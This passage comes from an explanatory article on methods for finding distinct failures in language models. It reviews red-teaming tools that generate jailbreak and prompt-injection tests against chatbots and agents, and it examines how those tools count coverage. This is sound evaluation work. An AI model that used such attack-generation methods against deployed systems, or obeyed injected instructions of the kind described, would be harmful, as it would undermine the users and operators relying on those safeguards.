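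The other problem is shape. Models give most of the probability to a few valid tokens and spread the rest thinly over a long tail, most of it invalid. Each invalid token is very unlikely, but there are so many that a higher temperature can give them most of the probability. Suppose that one valid token has a probability of 90 percent, nine other valid tokens have 1 percent each, and 10,000 invalid tokens share the last 1 percent equally:

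| Temperature | Favourite valid token | Nine other valid tokens | 10,000 invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 18% | 43% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

Raising the temperature helps at first, but the share of the nine less common valid tokens peaks at about 19 percent, near a temperature of 1.4, and then falls. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for an artificial model, whose coverage of a target distribution falls once the temperature passes a certain point and usually ends up lower than at a temperature of 1. They concluded that developers who want variety from temperature first have to train the model for coverage.

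The losses multiply over a response. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that almost never writes anything invalid can have a diversity of at most about 1/2ᵐ, where m is the number of points at which it has a real choice. With ten such points, the limit is about one in a thousand. The proof assumes that the model ranks every valid token above every invalid one, so the shape of the probability distribution is enough to cause the problem, even when the ranking is correct.

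Some of the tail is useful to testers, since a fluent answer that invents a refund policy may begin with an unlikely token. But most of the probability that a high temperature adds to the tail can go to text whose errors are less useful to find.

The amount of such text depends on the model. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models with up to 12 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, and the other seven lost at most 10. In the six fragile models, the share of responses that ran to the length limit or contained no usable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, but wrong answers did not become more common.

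Responses can also reach the length limit because the model writes long answers, so La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 read a sample of 152 responses from four models. Among the sampled Llama-3.1 responses that reached the limit, all those at temperature 1.3 were degenerate text, while all those at 0.7 were coherent answers that had been cut off. Discarding the least likely tokens recovered most of the accuracy lost at 1.3. La Rosa did not measure variety, so the higher temperature may also have produced some new and coherent answers.

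These results are a reason not to test simply by raising the temperature, because a failure found that way may almost never occur at the settings users get. A tester can correct for the higher temperature with importance sampling, but in long responses the weights can vary so much that a few samples dominate the estimate.

### Why gibberish inflates the count

Degenerate text is especially misleading when a tester counts new outputs, because no two pieces of gibberish are alike. Suppose 1,000 responses sampled at a temperature of 0.7 fall into 20 semantic classes. Another 1,000 sampled at 1.3 include 300 gibberish responses, and the other 700 fall into 22 classes. If the grouping rule gives every gibberish response its own class, the count rises from 20 to 322, although only two of the added classes are coherent. The 300 gibberish responses are all singletons, so the estimated missing mass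 is at least 30 percent, however thoroughly the tester has sampled the coherent responses.

A count of distinct failures has the same problem. A judge that checks whether each response answers the customer's question will correctly mark all 300 as failures, and a rule based on wording or embeddings may then count them as 300 different failures. But they may all have the same cause, a temperature that is too high for this model.

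Putting all the incoherent responses in a single class reduces the count to 23. The tester should still report the size of that class, because gibberish is a real failure if customers use the model at the same temperature. La Rosa's results suggest that testers can watch for gibberish without a judge by checking whether the share of responses that run to the length limit rises sharply between a low temperature and a higher one.

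## How do diversity-seeking tools search, and what do they count as covered?

A diversity-seeking search stores its past tests in an archive and uses them to decide what to try next. Raising the temperature also makes responses vary, but it doesn't steer them in any direction. Most diversity-seeking tools for language models come from red-teaming, in which testers look for prompts that make a model respond harmfully. These tools therefore tend to vary the prompts, but the responses may not vary with them.

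### MAP-Elites and Rainbow Teaming

MAP-Elites began as a method for design problems. An ordinary search for a fast robot returns the single fastest one it can find, while MAP-Elites looks for the fastest robot of every height and weight. The user supplies a quality score, such as speed, and a set of descriptors that place each design in a cell of a grid. The loop, as described by Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, is short:

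1. Generate some random designs and put each in its cell. If two designs belong in the same cell, keep the better one.
2. Pick a stored design at random and make a copy with a random change.
3. Measure the copy's quality and descriptors.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it beats the design already there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

A changed copy can land in any cell, so progress in one cell helps with others. For example, a shortened version of a fast tall robot may be the best medium-sized robot so far.

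Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied the method to prompts. Their main grid had ten categories of risk and ten styles of prompt, which makes 100 cells. For the shop's assistant, a tester could use the topic of the question and the customer's tone instead. One prompt would then go through the loop as follows:

1. The software picks a stored prompt at random, such as a polite question about delivery: "When will my order arrive?"
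2. It picks a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose stored prompts have low failure scores. This time it picks angry questions about refunds.
3. A language model called the mutator changes one attribute at a time. It first changes the topic ("How long do I have to return a kettle?") and then the tone ("This kettle is useless! How long have I got to send it back?").
4. The software checks that the new prompt doesn't share too much wording with the old one, and sends it to the assistant.
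5. The assistant replies that the customer has 90 days, when the real limit is 30.
6. A judge model compares this reply with the reply to the prompt that currently holds the cell. It does so several times, in both orders, and the majority decides which reply is worse.
7. If the new reply is worse, the new prompt takes over the cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared prompts with each other because a score with a fixed maximum can't separate two prompts that both reach it. After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92 percent of the 100 stored prompts drew an unsafe response from each of two Llama models, and 98 percent did for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The archive contributed to these results, since on a Llama 2 model the full method beat both a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that changed prompts only within their own cells.

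Mouret and Clune's loop measures a design before placing it, but Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell in advance, instructs the mutator to write a prompt for it, and doesn't check that the prompt fits. This avoids classifier errors and prevents whole categories from being left out. However, if the mutator doesn't make the customer angry as instructed, the polite prompt still goes into the angry cell. Keeping one prompt per cell can also lose distinct failures. If another angry question about refunds makes the assistant promise to refund postage, the archive keeps either that prompt or the one that produced the 90-day promise, but not both.

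### QDRT and RainbowPlus

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT), trained language models to write prompts for particular cells. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 prompt styles, or 154 cells. For a prompt x meant for category c and style s, the reward is the average over the target's responses y of

P(c | x, y) × P(s | x) × failure score(x, y)

The first two terms are a judge's probabilities that the prompt belongs in the requested cell, so a prompt scores low if it fails in the wrong way or has the wrong style. Four models share the 11 styles, and every 400 training steps the software reassigns each style, favoring the models that already produce it most. The archive keeps several prompts per cell during training.

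QDRT's coverage is the number of filled cells divided by 154. A prompt can fill an empty cell however low its failure score is. Wang and colleagues also report the sum of the failure scores, taking the best prompt in each cell. Dividing that sum by the number of filled cells gives a rough average score per filled cell, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of prompts | Llama-3.1-8B: coverage | Average score | Gemma-2-9B: coverage | Average score | Qwen2.5-7B: coverage | Average score |
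|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing test sets | 11% | 0.39 | 12% | 0.12 | 13% | 0.15 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 0.52 | 66% | 0.52 | 46% | 0.85 |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 0.70 | 75% | 0.67 | 80% | 0.82 |
| QDRT | 96% | 0.69 | 98% | 0.62 | 98% | 0.86 |

The existing test sets count as covering 12 percent of the grid for Gemma, but with an average score of only 0.12, so most of those cells probably contain prompts that the model handled safely. QDRT's advantage over GFlowNets, a method that samples varied prompts without using the grid, comes almost entirely from filling more cells. On average, the prompts in those cells are no more likely to make the model fail. This comparison also favours QDRT because it is the only trained method whose reward depends on the cells.

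Rainbow Teaming does much worse here than its own full grids would suggest. Wang and colleagues used judge models to assign every prompt to a cell, including those from Rainbow Teaming. Some gaps may be cells the search never reached, and others may come from prompts that didn't match the cells they were written for.

To check that the result didn't depend on one judge of style, Wang and colleagues relabelled the prompts with a model that hadn't been used in training. QDRT's total score fell by 2 to 10 percent, depending on the target, but remained well above that of GFlowNets. They didn't determine how much the results would change with a different set of categories.

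*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) changed what a cell stores by keeping every sufficiently different prompt with a failure score above 0.6. It scores each candidate separately, because comparing 20 candidates with 50 stored prompts in pairs would take 1,000 comparisons. For one target model, Ministral-8B, it collected an average of 10,418 unique prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

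The hundredfold difference comes from the storage rule, since a grid with 100 cells and one prompt per cell can't hold more than 100 prompts. Dang and colleagues also measured diversity by the share of words that prompts have in common, but only for a version that kept the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. On that measure, RainbowPlus and Rainbow Teaming were about equal. We can't tell from these figures how many distinct failures the 10,418 prompts produced.

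### Rewards for novelty

A grid needs categories that someone has chosen in advance. A novelty reward needs only a way to measure how much a new test resembles old ones. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trained a small language model to write prompts with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. Without a novelty term, such a model soon finds a few prompts that work and repeats them. Hong and colleagues therefore added a bonus for randomness and two novelty terms. One penalises word sequences that past prompts already contain. The other uses embeddings. If φ(x) is the embedding of prompt x, then

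novelty(x) = −Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)) over all past prompts x′

The reward for any prompt falls as similar ones accumulate. But, like the total distances that Barus and colleagues used, this sum can hide a close match with one past test. Suppose the archive holds nine questions about delivery and one about refunds:

| Next prompt | Similarity to each delivery question | Similarity to the refund question | Novelty |
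|---|---|---|---|
| Another delivery question | 0.7 | 0.1 | −6.4 |
| The same refund question again | 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.9 |
| A first question about gift cards | 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.0 |

The exact repeat scores slightly higher than the new topic because it is so unlike the nine delivery questions. Hong and colleagues' other novelty term would penalise it for repeating earlier wording, but might miss a paraphrase. Measuring only the distance to the nearest past test, as in the original adaptive random testing method, would avoid the problem.

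The novelty reward also depends on which tests the archive contains. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a version of this method that compared prompts only with the last ten batches, so an older idea could count as new again. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) compares prompts only with past successes. This saves memory, but the search can keep retrying something that has never worked without losing any novelty reward.

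Hong and colleagues found that their method produced much more varied prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning, and at least as many toxic responses. A rival method, which rewarded variety in the target model's responses, did not produce varied prompts. They explain that a repeated prompt can still draw varied responses. But they scored every method on the variety of its prompts, so the result is little evidence of which reward is better for exploring an output space. A tester who cares about responses might be happy to reuse a prompt that keeps producing new kinds of failure.

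### Sampling in proportion to reward

GFlowNets, short for generative flow networks, get variety from the training objective itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for prompts with the highest reward, while a GFlowNet tries to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, used the reward

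R(x) = exp(average of ln(failure score) / β) × p(x)^(1/γ)

The average is over several of the target's responses to prompt x, and p(x) is the probability of the prompt under an ordinary language model, which keeps the prompts natural. The settings β and γ determine how strongly the two parts count. Training then minimises

(ln[Z × P(x) / R(x)])²

where P(x) is the probability that the trained model writes x, and Z is a number that it learns along the way. This loss is zero for every prompt only when P(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the proportional rule.

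Suppose that three equally natural prompts have failure scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. An optimiser would eventually write only the first. A GFlowNet would write them 50, 45 and 5 percent of the time with β at 1, and 74, 26 and practically 0 percent of the time with β at 0.1. Lee and colleagues found it difficult to set β and γ so that the prompts were natural, effective and varied at once. They therefore added a second stage, which collects the prompts that passed fixed thresholds during training and trains a fresh copy of the model to imitate them, weighting each equally.

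Averaging logarithms makes this reward unsuitable for finding occasional failures. If one of a prompt's ten responses scores 0.99 and the other nine score 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.10, but the average of the logarithms gives a reward of 0.002 when β is 1. A prompt whose responses all score 0.10 gets a reward 50 times as high, although none of its responses is a clear failure.

The proportional rule also applies to individual texts rather than semantic classes. If 990 prompts lead to one failure, ten lead to another, and all have the same reward, a perfectly trained GFlowNet will spend 99 percent of its tests on the first failure, though it will vary the wording.

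### Varying the responses to one prompt

Verbalized sampling is one simple way to explore the responses to a fixed prompt, and it needs no training. The tester asks the model to write several responses and give each a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The software then picks one joke at random, weighted by those probabilities. Annotators tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their preferences teaches models to produce it. Verbalized sampling aims to counter this effect.

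The stated probabilities are text that the model writes, not the token probabilities it samples from, so a tester can't use them to estimate how often a failure would reach users. It is also unclear how much they add to simply requesting a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions to compare the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers. After 50 answers, the plain request had covered 89 percent of the possible answers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 90 percent for GPT-4o, while verbalized sampling had covered 79 and 69 percent. By 1,000 answers, the two methods were within about two percentage points of each other.

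Randomised presentation instead changes the order and labels in the prompt without changing the problem. Suppose three people must each take a different desk, and the rules allow two arrangements. For each request, the software shuffles the rules and relabels the desks, then translates the answers back to the original labels before counting them.

In a comparison from November 2026, Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested both methods on puzzles with between two and six known solutions. They measured breadth, where B is the number of solutions and qᵢ is the share of valid answers that give solution i:

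breadth = 1 / (B × Σ qᵢ²)

Breadth is the Hill number at a = 2, divided by the number of solutions. If a puzzle has four solutions and the model gives only two of them, equally often, breadth is 50 percent.

By default, all six models strongly favoured one solution per puzzle. On artificial puzzles with abstract labels, randomised presentation raised breadth by 28 to 43 percentage points. In the three models on which Hou and Tang compared the two methods, it raised breadth by 23 to 24 points more than verbalized sampling did. Asking for a random choice changed breadth by only −3 to +2 points. On logic puzzles in ordinary language, randomised presentation raised breadth by 13 to 31 points. It beat verbalized sampling in two of four models, with no clear difference in the other two. Validity mostly held up, although it fell by 4 points in one small model on the ordinary-language puzzles.

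Hou and Tang explain these results by the order in which a search would try the possibilities. On new artificial puzzles, a simple ordered search predicted the solutions the models gave most often better than the rival rule. When Hou and Tang added clues that left only one solution, the three main models found it 95 to 100 percent of the time on these puzzles, even if they had rarely given it before. The models could therefore produce the other solutions, and the order of the prompt partly determined which one they gave.

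Shuffling a prompt adds variety only if the order of its text affects the model's answer. When the models scheduled meetings, most favoured the earliest possible time, and shuffling the participants and their busy periods didn't broaden any model's answers. Different models also tended to favour the same solutions. Any two did so on 63 to 91 percent of the artificial puzzles, so sending the same prompt to a second model may add less variety than a tester would expect.

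This experiment measures the variety of correct solutions and excludes every invalid answer from its breadth score, so it doesn't show whether either method finds more distinct failures. Also, a failure found with a shuffled prompt may occur less often with the original wording, or not at all.

### What the tools count

Three newer tools test agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending emails or editing files. The tools look for cases where instructions hidden in a web page or message lead the agent to do something its user didn't ask for.

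- Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, combine nine kinds of risk with twelve strategies, which makes 108 pairings. A running tally shows which combinations have few tests, and the generator gives those priority. It also receives a summary of recurring patterns to avoid.
- He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, count successful combinations of a consequence, a method and an environment, such as a mailbox or calendar. One part of the tool looks for new combinations, and another follows up promising ones.
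- Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, work through a published list of techniques, which has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The tool writes a test for every sub-technique and then revises the ones that fail to influence the agent.

All of these tools can report that they covered something, but they count quite different things:

| Tool | What it counts | Source of the labels | Must the target fail? |
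|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Prompt attributes: risk category and style | The cell chosen before the mutator writes the prompt | No, but it reports the share of stored prompts that succeed |
| QDRT | A prompt attribute (style) and a partly response-based one (risk category) | Judge models, which read the prompt for style and both texts for risk | No |
| AutoRedClaw | Pairings of an intended consequence and a technique | The plan for each test | Yes |
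| ASPIRE | Combinations of consequence, technique and environment | The plan for each test, with a check that the consequence occurred | Yes |
| AutoPI | Techniques | Annotators, who read the text of each successful test | Yes |

AutoRedClaw tests agents that keep files and memories between tasks. Within its first 500 successful tests, it reached more than 95 of the 108 pairings in one of its two testing stages and more than 65 in the other. These results are stronger than QDRT's filled cells because each test ends with a check of the files or application records. But the labels still come from the plan, even if a test succeeds in some way other than the planned strategy.

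In ASPIRE, failure rate and coverage rank the two halves of the search in opposite orders. With only the part that follows up promising tests, 45.5 percent of tests triggered a failure, but they covered just 24 combinations. With only the part that looks for new combinations, 40.0 percent triggered a failure and they covered 81. Using both parts raised the results to 52.4 percent and 96 combinations. Each part can propose up to eight tests per round, so if that limit stayed the same when one part was removed, the full version also had up to twice as many chances to find failures and new combinations.

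### Normalised entropy

He and colleagues also measured how evenly ASPIRE's successes were spread. If K is the number of categories and pᵢ is the share of successful combinations in category i, then normalised entropy is

H_norm = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln K

The score is 1 when all categories are equally common and 0 when every success falls in one category. Dividing by ln K allows comparison between lists of different lengths. Across four attacking models, the scores for methods ranged only from 0.77 to 0.79. The scores for consequences ranged from 0.59 for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite to 0.90 for Gemini-3.7-Flash, so the successes of Flash-Lite, the weaker model, were much more concentrated on a few kinds of harm.

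A search can miss a category entirely and still score close to 1, although He and colleagues say this score heavily penalises a search that misses rare categories. For example, a search that spreads its successes evenly over nine of ten categories scores ln 9 / ln 10, or 0.95. The score also depends on which categories K includes. Successes split equally between two categories score 1 if K includes only those two, but 0.30 if it includes ten, so readers need the list of categories as well as the score.

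### AutoPI's circularity checks

AutoPI generates tests from a list of techniques and then measures coverage with the same list, so it could score well merely because it was built to match the measure. To address this, Damianakis and Psounis put every tool's successful tests through the same labelling procedure, which used only the text of the test, not the technique the tool had intended.

On AgentDojo, a standard collection of agent tasks, the thorough version of AutoPI succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. PIMiner, the best of three rival tools by this count, succeeded with 22. Another rival, Climbing the Hill, succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI but with only 21 techniques, and more than 99 percent of its successes used the same one.

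The number of techniques a tool reaches depends partly on how many successes it has, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared equal samples. With 98 successes each, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5, which suggests that many of AutoPI's extra techniques appear in only a few of its successes. The lead is larger, 26.0 to 20.8, in scenarios where AgentDojo's standard test didn't work.

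Another check measured how far apart the embeddings of the successful tests were, without using the list. In the scenarios where the standard test didn't work, AutoPI's tests were the most varied under both embedding models. Across all scenarios, PIMiner matched AutoPI under one embedding model and beat it under the other. Together, these checks make it unlikely that AutoPI's lead is purely circular, but the lead is smaller and less consistent than 31 to 22 suggests.

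The order reversed on a small benchmark with 41 scenarios. In equal samples there, PIMiner averaged 16.9 techniques, Climbing the Hill 13.5 and AutoPI 8.8. A typical PIMiner test combines about five techniques, while an AutoPI test uses fewer than two, so a few PIMiner tests can cover much of the list. When Damianakis and Psounis reduced the AgentDojo samples to eight successes, they got the same order as on the small benchmark, and AutoPI led only in samples of 60 or more. A tool can therefore raise this kind of coverage by putting more techniques into each test, even if only one of them made the test succeed.

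Small samples can also make percentages look more impressive than they are. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI covered 25 to 400 percent more classes than its rivals against Claude Haiku 5.5, the hardest target. AutoPI reached five of six classes, while the rivals reached four, two and one. These counts come from only four to six successes per tool.

### A full grid can contain one failure

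High coverage of prompts or techniques doesn't show that the responses varied. Suppose the shop's tester builds a grid of four customer tones and three question lengths, and each of the twelve cells produces one of the twelve wrong refund answers from the earlier example. Every cell contains a failure, so coverage is 100 percent even under the stricter rule that AutoPI uses. But the answers make only three different false claims, all caused by one missing document. If all twelve answers had promised 90 days, coverage would still be 100 percent.

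The agent tools have the same weakness to different degrees. AutoPI takes each scenario's unwanted action from the benchmark, so 31 working techniques could in principle all lead to the same action. ASPIRE counts consequences, but in combination with methods and environments, so one consequence reached by four methods in six environments adds 24 to its total. He et al. also report the number of distinct consequences separately, which is more useful for judging how varied the failures are.

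Rainbow Teaming includes a partial check of this kind. One of its two measures of success requires the response to violate the risk category assigned to the cell, so a prompt can't succeed in the fraud row by producing something unrelated to fraud. The other axis, the style of the prompt, has no such requirement, so ten prompts in the same row could all draw nearly the same response.

A tester can avoid the problem by using descriptors of the response, such as which false claim it contains. The software can't choose one of these cells in advance, because the response is unknown until the prompt has been run. It has to read the response before placing the test, as in Mouret and Clune's original loop. The twelve refund prompts would fill three cells in that archive.

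## Does seeking diversity find more distinct failures than sampling by likelihood?

Spreading tests out makes common failures less likely to appear and rare ones more likely. A short calculation shows when that is worth doing. If each test has a probability pᵢ of producing a failure in class i, the expected number of distinct failures after n independent tests is

Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a model has ten classes of failure. One has a probability of 1 percent, the other nine have 0.001 percent each, and the tester can run 1,000 tests. Sampling by likelihood draws failures with these probabilities. An idealised diversity-seeking search divides the output space into cells, with each class of failure filling exactly one cell, and draws each test from a randomly chosen cell.

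| How the tester chooses 1,000 tests | Chance of finding the common failure | Rare failures found, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By likelihood | almost 100% | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| Evenly over 1,000 cells | 63% | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Evenly over 10,000 cells | 10% | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Half by likelihood, half over 1,000 cells | almost 100% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Half by likelihood, half over 10,000 cells | 99% | 0.48 | 1.5 |

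With 1,000 cells, the even search finds nearly six times as many distinct failures as likelihood-based sampling, which would need about 89,000 responses to match it. Above about 8,700 cells, the even search no longer finds more distinct failures. With a million cells, it would find about 0.01 failures on average.

The search over 1,000 cells also finds fewer failures if they don't each fill a cell of their own. If only a tenth of the responses in each failing cell fail, it finds 0.95 failures instead of 6.3. It also finds 0.95 if all ten failures share one cell and are equally common there. Seeking diversity gains nothing when the failures are already equally common. If each had a probability of 0.1 percent, likelihood-based sampling would find 6.3 of them without any cells.

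At best, the even search has a 37 percent chance of missing the common failure, which accounts for 99 percent of the failing responses users would get. Splitting the budget between the two strategies avoids this. With 10,000 cells, the split also does better than either strategy alone, because a second 500 likelihood-based samples would add almost nothing to the first 500.

Real searches differ from this idealised one. They choose prompts and can't choose the cell of the response, and they learn from earlier results, which can help them or trap them in one region. Only experiments can show how well they do, and the experiments compare diversity-seeking search with three different rivals:

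- **Reward-seeking search** looks for the tests with the highest failure scores and ignores variety.
- **Random testing** picks inputs, or the features of inputs, at random.
- **The model's own sampling** takes realistic prompts and lets the model's probabilities decide the responses.

If diversity search beats one baseline, that is weak evidence that it would beat others. Reward-seeking search, for example, can be a weak baseline when the goal is to find distinct failures, because it may find the same failure hundreds of times.

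### How reward-seeking search narrows

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing directly. In each of three runs, an attacking model with 14 billion parameters learned to write prompts that made a smaller model comply with requests it should refuse. The attacker earned a reward only for success, and the smaller model received safety training along the way. At each checkpoint the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 requests. If d_b(u) is the average embedding distance between the prompts for request b after u updates, then the share of the original variety that remains is

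retention = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

In two of the runs, retention rose at first, to as much as 1.66, and then fell. At the final checks it was between 0.61 and 0.63. Part of the drop may reflect longer prompts, which tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only prompts of similar length, retention was between 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided when to stop training after seeing intermediate results, which could exaggerate the final figures.

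The trained attacker's prompts were less varied, but it still caused more distinct failures if each request counts as its own failure. With eight tries per request, it succeeded on all 26 requests, while the untrained attacker succeeded on 4 to 6. A tester might accept less varied prompts in exchange for that. Tava didn't include a diversity-seeking attacker, so the experiment can't show whether one would have done better.

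### Distinct successes in 1,024 prompts

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, did compare the two kinds of search. They collected 1,024 prompts from each of several methods and sent them to a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A prompt succeeded if its five sampled responses had an average toxicity score above 0.5. They then grouped the successful prompts by embedding, with a similarity threshold of 0.7, and counted the groups:

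| Source of prompts | Prompts that succeeded | Groups of successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking reinforcement learning | 92% | 3 |
| The same with a novelty reward | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Untrained model shown a few examples | 3% | 21 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker | 7% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

The reward-seeking method had about 940 successes, but they fell into three groups. Stable-GFlowNet had about as many successes, spread across 134 groups, which is strong evidence that a diversity-seeking search can find more distinct failures than a reward-seeking one.

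A method with a low success rate can still find a good number of distinct failures. Only about 26 of the untrained model's prompts succeeded, but they fell into 21 groups, more than either the novelty reward or the ordinary GFlowNet produced. Jailbreak-R1 had about 75 successes, and nearly every one was in its own group.

The budgets also favour the trained methods, because the 1,024 prompts don't include the thousands that an attacker sends to the target during training. With the same total number of calls, the untrained model could have sent many more prompts and probably found more groups.

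The untrained model's disadvantage also shrank on models that Stable-GFlowNet hadn't trained against. On gpt-oss-20B, Stable-GFlowNet's prompts produced 90 groups and the untrained model's produced 78, a difference well within the variation between runs. On Gemma3-4B the figures were 35 and 24, and on Qwen3-4B they were 37 and 4.

Stable-GFlowNet's advantage over the ordinary GFlowNet comes from three changes. First, Kwon and colleagues compare prompts in pairs, so that the attacker no longer has to learn the constant Z:

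loss = [ln(P(x₁) / P(x₂)) − ln(R(x₁) / R(x₂))]²

Here P is the probability that the attacker writes a prompt, and R is the prompt's reward. The training also ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since random variation in the target's responses could explain the difference. A filter gives no reward to prompts whose least likely tokens are too improbable, which removes gibberish.

The filter made the largest difference. Replacing the older penalty for unnatural text with the filter raised the ordinary GFlowNet's count from 14 groups to 67. Comparing pairs raised it to 108, and ignoring near-ties raised it to 121. Much of the improvement in variety therefore came from defining acceptable text better rather than from pushing harder for variety.

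All these counts describe prompts, not responses, and they rise with the similarity threshold.

### Using repairs to compare failures

Testers can compare two methods without relying on any threshold by training the target to refuse one method's prompts and then checking whether the other method's prompts still work. Any that do expose failures that the training didn't fix. After Kwon and colleagues trained the target on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, 22.5 percent of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts still succeeded. When they trained it on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts instead, only 0.03 percent of the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts did.

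Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, made such repairs part of the search. Their method works in rounds:

1. The attacker trains against the target and stores the prompts that succeed.
2. The target receives safety training on all the stored prompts, so those prompts no longer earn a reward.
3. The attacker returns to its original state and starts again on the repaired target.
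4. After the last round, a fresh attacker learns from the prompts of all the rounds.

With the same number of reward queries, this method found many failures that an ordinary GFlowNet missed. Its prompts succeeded 31.28 percent of the time on a target trained to refuse the GFlowNet's prompts, while the GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07 percent of the time on a target trained to refuse this method's prompts. The repairs added only about 6 percent to the training time. Variety rose with each round until the fifth, then levelled off.

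These results are better evidence of distinct failures than a count of clusters, but a target that learns to refuse almost anything suspicious will also resist prompts that exploit unrelated weaknesses. Yun and colleagues checked that the repaired model kept its scores on six general benchmarks, but these benchmarks don't measure whether it refuses harmless requests. A failure found in a later round may exist only in the repaired model, so a tester should rerun the prompt on the original.

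Yun and colleagues also found that embedding distance overstated how varied the prompts from older methods were. The novelty reward and the GFlowNet both scored fairly well on it, although most of their prompts belonged to a few categories of harm. Every example prompt from the GFlowNet was about privacy. They therefore proposed a second measure, the share of prompt pairs that a classifier puts in different categories. On this measure, their own method's prompts were clearly the most varied.

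### More species, but not more variety

Evolutionary searches often preserve variety by dividing their tests into species and choosing parents from each. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared an ordinary evolutionary search with versions that used four different ways of forming species. Each version had ten runs of 2,000 tests on Llama-3.1-8B, starting from the same 50 prompts. A prompt could join a species by being close either to its best member or to any well-connected member, which allows long chains of prompts to form. The software measured closeness either by embeddings or by a model's judgment of whether two prompts entail each other.

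| How species form | Typical number of species | Median score of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No species | none | 0.60 |
| Close to the best member, by embedding | 89 | 0.69 |
| Close to the best member, by entailment | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Chains, by embedding | 55 | 0.80 |
| Chains, by entailment | 2 | 0.80 |

The score is a moderation tool's rating of how harmful the responses are, from 0 to 1. The versions with chains look better, but ten runs were too few to establish this. In every version, the 50 best prompts became more alike as the search went on, and having more species didn't reliably slow this loss of diversity.

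With embeddings, only 1.7 percent of the prompts in a species were off its topic in an earlier collection of 3,139 prompts. With entailment, the figure was 81 percent, because chains of loosely related prompts had joined most of the collection into one species. The entailment test worked well for Lamb and colleagues' factual answers, but it doesn't suit requests, because entailment is a relation between statements that can be true or false.

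The two versions with chains had the same median score but very different successes. Among the highest-scoring results, the embedding version had 21 species covering 20 topics. The entailment version had 70 prompts that belonged to no species. These prompts covered seven topics, and 34 of them were associated with a single starting prompt.

### STELLAR-D: diversified, plain and random search

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) compares diversified search with a reward-seeking search and random testing. The tests covered the safety of six language models, two in-car navigation assistants and two assistants that control functions such as windows and heating. With different underlying models, this made 18 configurations. Each method had six two-hour runs per configuration, for more than a million tests in total.

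All the searches describe a test by its features. For a navigation request, these might be a polite tone, an Italian restaurant, a minimum rating of 4 and a missing word. A language model turns the features into a request, the assistant answers, and the software scores the answer. The plain search, called STELLAR, then swaps and changes features among the tests that came closest to failing. The diversified search, STELLAR-D, differs in two ways:

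- It keeps an archive of failures and also favours tests whose wording is far from the nearest archived failure.
- It regularly replaces some of the tests that didn't fail. One version picks the replacements at random, and the other, STELLAR-DS, draws several candidates for each place and keeps the one farthest from the archive.

The table shows averages for four of the five groups of systems, using STELLAR-DS as the diversified search:

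| System | Failures per run: plain | Diversified | Random | Coverage: plain | Diversified | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safety | 207 | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open source | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car control, open source | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

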